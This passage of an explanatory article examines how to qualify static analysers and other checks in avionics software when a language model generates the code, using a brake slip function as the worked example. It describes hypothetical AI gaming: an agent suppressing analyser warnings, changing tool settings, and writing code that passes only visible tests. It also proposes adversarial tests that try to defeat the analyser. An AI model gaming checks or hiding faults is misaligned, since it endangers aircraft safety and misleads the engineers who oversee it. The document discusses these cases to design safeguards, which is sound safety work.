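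There is less reason to demand TQL-1. Pothon points out that many tool defects cannot affect safety. If a code generator crashes or writes code that the compiler rejects, there is no program to install, and a wrong comment does no harm. A checker that crashes or raises a false alarm only wastes time. A checker is dangerous when it misses an error that later steps also miss, and under criterion 3 the team still has to run every test.

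Even TQL-4 would exclude some commercial analysers, because their vendors may not release the development data. It is also uncertain how much safety requiring TQL-4 would add. Pothon gives no data on whether tools at TQL-4 miss fewer errors than tools at TQL-5. A better-documented analyser will also still pass the slip function if someone sets it up for a 32-bit processor.

### Requiring a certificate with every verdict

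With a proof certificate, the team no longer has to trust the analyser's reasoning. The plan would state that the team accepts a report of "no overflow" only if a small, separately qualified program has checked the certificate. For the slip function, the certificate could list the ranges that the analyser calculated for the speeds, their difference and the product. The program would confirm that each range follows from the earlier ones and fits the integer that holds it. It should read the integer sizes from the compiler's settings, because if it took them from the certificate, it would repeat any mistake in the analyser's settings.

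In Tan's framework, a checked certificate can count as proof, whereas tests on examples only support the claim that a checker is sound. Tan notes that SAT solvers, which look for solutions to formulas with true-or-false variables, can produce certificates, and that researchers have formally verified some of the programs that check those certificates.

This requirement probably protects against bugs in the analyser better than the other five. But a tool cannot always produce a complete certificate, as the trials of Kind 2 showed. The plan therefore has to specify what happens without one, such as a manual review, and require the rejection of any certificate with steps that the checker accepts without checking. The checker may have bugs too, as Lean's kernel did, but it has far less code to examine.

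### Using two dissimilar tools

A second analyser may report an overflow that the first one misses. Pothon calls two tools dissimilar if they meet the same operational requirements and someone has taken measures to prevent both from making the same error on the same input. Both must also perform the same check. A tool that looks for overflows and one that looks for unused code do not back each other up. He suggests these levels:

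| Use of the tools | One tool | Two dissimilar tools |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion 2, Level A or B | TQL-4 | Both at TQL-5 |
| Criterion 2, Level C or D | TQL-5 | One at TQL-5, the other at TQL-5 or unqualified |
| Criterion 3, any level | TQL-5 | One at TQL-5, the other at TQL-5 or unqualified |

Using two tools would mainly help a team that wants to drop its robustness tests but cannot get the vendor's data for TQL-4. The team could qualify two analysers at TQL-5 itself. Under criterion 3, a second tool saves no qualification work, because one of the two must still be qualified. However, Pothon knows of projects that got approval to use two unqualified tools for simple jobs, such as comparing files. He thinks qualifying such widely used programs would add little confidence, because it would probably not find their remaining errors.

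These levels are only Pothon's opinion, since the Forum for Aeronautical Software could not reach a consensus. He advises applicants to discuss the levels with the authority case by case and as early as possible. He also rejects an analogy with aircraft systems, where a company can sometimes develop two independent items at Level B instead of one at Level A. Those items fly with the aircraft, while a tool affects it only through the development process.

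The value of a second tool depends on how often both tools miss the same fault. One experiment suggests that separate development does not guarantee independent errors. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from the same specification without discussing it with each other. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on a million random inputs, and the researchers compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

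Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs, given the programs' individual failure rates. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99 per cent confidence. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California 936 times. By chance, they would have shared about two failures, but they shared 325. Many other pairs never failed together.

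About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, checked for an angle of 0 or 180 degrees but not both. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' mathematical understanding, not the specification.

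Some supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. Knight and Leveson had drawn cautious conclusions from one small application, and they did not claim that writing several versions never helps.

The programs were not checkers, so the figures do not apply to analysers, but a team could test analysers the same way. If two analysers each missed ten of 500 faulty functions, they would share about 0.2 misses on average by chance, so even three or four shared misses would be strong evidence of a common weakness.

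A second tool requires another licence, often another qualification, and time to resolve cases where the two tools disagree. Cost was long a major objection to writing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to create and that people are experimenting with multiple versions again. A company might now have a language model write its second analyser. But if a related model also writes the slip function, the analyser and the function may contain the same misunderstanding.

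### Qualifying the tool with code written to defeat it

Tests based on the tool operational requirements (TOR) cover faults that the user has thought of. To find others, the brake team could ask the language model to write functions that overflow but still pass the analyser. The plan would specify how long the search lasts and how the team confirms each fault, for example by running the function on the 16-bit processor. Every confirmed fault would count as a known problem that the vendor must fix or the team must exclude from the credit it claims.

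Tan did this on a small scale before his wing-spar study, testing his checking program on 32 cases that included deliberately altered versions of a correct design program. The checking program made the expected decision every time. A language model could try thousands of alterations, including some that no engineer would think of.

Such a search can list a tool's weaknesses but doesn't measure its miss rate, and finding no weaknesses is little proof that there are none. Bloomfield and Rushby consider red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, a weak form of assurance.

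To estimate how many faults get through in normal work, the team could examine a sample of the artifacts the tool accepted. By the calculation Tan gives, if 299 independent artifacts contain no faults, the team can be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of accepted artifacts are faulty. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent requires 2,995 fault-free artifacts. The result reflects both the tool and the generator, so the team does not need to know how often the model is right. But engineers must recognise every fault in the sample, and the result holds only for similar work by the same version of the model.

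A new model therefore requires repeating both the search and the sampling. This could happen several times in one aircraft project and would be the main cost.

### Limiting attempts and hiding some checks

Tan allowed the AI system three attempts. If the checking program had rejected all three, an engineer would have written the design program, subject to the same checks. If the engineer's program had failed too, the work would have stopped.

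The table below applies different limits to the earlier project with 900 easy functions and 100 hard ones, where the tool misses 1 per cent of faults.

| Attempts allowed per function | Faulty functions accepted | Functions left for engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 187 |
| 3 | 4 | 95 |
| 10 | 10 | 82 |
| No limit | 51 | 0 |

With three attempts, nearly all the functions left for engineers are hard ones, and the number of faulty functions falls from 51 to 4. Engineers will also make mistakes in the 95 functions they write, so the real improvement is smaller.

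The plan has to define what counts as an attempt. Tan did not count one run that failed because of a wrong file path before the AI-generated program had started. That seems fair, but an engineer under time pressure could find similar reasons to discard real failures, or reword the prompt and restart the count. The team should keep the record of attempts where neither the agent nor its users can edit it.

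Hiding some checks from the generator helps catch code that passes only the tests it can see. The AI system in Tan's study had no access to the checking program or to the engineer's reference version. The brake team could show the agent the analyser's warnings but keep the tests of the slip values on another machine. The agent would then repair fewer faults by itself, because it would not know which test had failed. Each rejection also reveals something about the hidden tests, so the team should reserve a final set that it runs only once.

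### Approving the specification, assumptions and settings

Stricter checking does not help much if the specification is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification. They attribute all modern aircraft failures to requirements validation, which should show that the safety requirements cover every hazard. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the requirements did not cover a fault in a single sensor.

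Under this requirement, a named engineer approves the tool's settings, the formal statement it will check, and every assumption or suppressed warning. Software can then confirm that these haven't changed. Before the AI system started, Tan recorded digital fingerprints of his specifications, criteria and main tools (61 entries), and he found them unchanged after the run. The same precaution would reveal that an agent had switched the analyser from 16 to 32 bits.

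The engineer can still approve a flawed rule, as Tan did in his study. He was calculating the stress in a wing spar, the main beam of a wing, using software that divides the beam into a mesh of small elements. He approved a rule that accepted a stress value only if refining the mesh changed it by no more than 5 per cent. The rule excluded the fixed end of the beam, where he expected an unreliable peak, but a similar peak appeared at the other end and rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals with the finer mesh.

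Even the higher value was only about half the limit allowed for the metal, so Tan could easily have excluded that end too and recorded a pass. But he had fixed the rule in advance, so he referred the result to engineering judgement and left any change to the rule for a future run.

This requirement takes engineers' time, and it fails if they approve documents without studying them. The specification for the slip function might fit on one page, but the one for a whole brake controller could run to hundreds.

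### Choosing a mechanism for each unit of work

A project need not apply all six requirements everywhere. Tan's framework divides a project into units of work and assigns one of five mechanisms to each:

| Mechanism | When it applies | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | An approved formal statement and a sound checker exist | Accepted artifacts satisfy the formal statement |
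| Statistical check | Similar work recurs and experts can judge a sample | The error rate among accepted artifacts is below a limit, with stated confidence |
| Human judgement | No suitable check exists, or a person must decide | An authorised person produced or accepted the result, which may still be wrong |
| Established tool | A tool already does the job and AI would add nothing | No AI output replaces the tool's result |
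| No AI | AI cannot or may not help | No AI output contributes |

Of the 17 units in the wing-spar study, ten relied on human judgement and six on established tools. Only the design program, written by Claude Opus 5.5, had deterministic checks, and it passed all 23 on the first attempt.

Tan also derives a condition for comparing an AI-assisted process with the one it replaces. This gives a more precise meaning to the avionics principle of equivalent confidence. Among the cases where the check accepts the AI's artifact, let q be the share that the old process would have got wrong. Let η be the share of accepted artifacts that violate the formal statement, and γ the share that satisfy it but not the real requirement. If the cases that the check rejects go to a process as good as the old one, the probability of a correct result changes by at least

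P(accepted) × (q − η − γ)

If the checker is sound, η is 0 and the formula gives the exact change. Suppose programmers would have made mistakes in 1 in 100 of the accepted functions, while 2 in 100 of the model's accepted functions contain a fault like the unwanted cut-off at 20 km/h. The new process is then worse than the old one, even though the checker never makes a mistake.

The formula covers one recurring type of work, and Tan does not claim that sound results for each unit make the whole project sound. He judged the results himself, and the soundness of his checking program rests on tests and code review, not a proof. He did not show that the operating system isolated the AI-generated code. He also had no manual process to compare with, so he does not claim that the method saves time.

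### The case against raising the bar

Stricter qualification can make software less safe if it discourages companies from using good tools. According to Pothon, the committee behind DO-330 kept the requirements for TQL-5 light for this reason. Suppose an analyser misses 1 overflow in 100 and human reviewers miss 20 in 100. A stricter standard halves the analyser's miss rate, but some projects find it too expensive and go back to manual review. If more than about 1 project in 40 goes back, more overflows get through than before.

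The safety record also favours leaving the rules alone. Bloomfield and Rushby describe aviation's verification methods as mainly code reviews, static analysis and testing, which are elementary, slow and expensive but well understood. If these methods have never caused an accident, it is hard to justify making them more demanding for everyone. But that record comes from software that people wrote slowly enough for other people to review, so it provides little evidence about a model that submits fifty versions of a function overnight.

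A reasonable compromise would leave TQL-5 unchanged for human-written code and add requirements only when an unqualified AI system produces the artifact. A company that found the added requirements too expensive could have a programmer write the function instead. Regulators would also have to stop companies from keeping the model and replacing the analyser with manual review, because reviewers may already have trouble keeping up with the volume.

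### Applying the requirements to the slip function

The next table shows how the six requirements would deal with four faults on the airliner project.

| Requirement | Analyser bug hides an overflow in a macro | Someone sets the analyser to 32 bits | Agent suppresses a warning | Function returns 0 below 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher qualification level | Likely to help | No help | No help | No help |
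| Certificates | Reveal it | Reveal it if the small program gets the integer size elsewhere | Reveal it | No help |
| Two dissimilar tools | Reveal it if the second handles macros | Reveal it if different people set them up | May reveal it | No help |
| Code written to defeat the tool | Likely to reveal it | Reveals it if the team runs the code on the real processor | Reveals the loophole if the model tries it | No help |
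| Limited attempts and hidden checks | Make it less likely | No help from limits; a hidden test may reveal the overflow | The record may reveal it | A hidden low-speed test reveals it |
| Human approval | No help | Reveals it | Reveals it | Helps if the specification covers low speeds and someone checks the code against it |

The team could start with approvals and a limit on attempts, which take little effort and need nothing from the analyser's vendor. An engineer would fix the 16-bit setting, forbid comments that suppress warnings, and approve a specification that gives the slip formula for every speed above zero. The language model would get three attempts and would not see the test at 15 km/h. Before relying on the analyser, the team would have the model try to write code with overflows that the analyser misses. If the model succeeded by using macros, the team could ban arithmetic in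 macros.

If the team keeps all its robustness tests, the analyser needs only TQL-5 under DO-330. Certificates or a second analyser become much more useful if the team wants to drop some of those tests.

A guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby recommend would free the locked wheel on the icy taxiway even if all these checks failed. It could be a small on-board program that releases the brake whenever a wheel has stopped turning while the aircraft is still rolling, whatever the slip function returns. Engineers would have to develop the guard themselves to a high level of assurance, and it would not release the brake when the overflow produces −3 per cent while the wheel is still turning.
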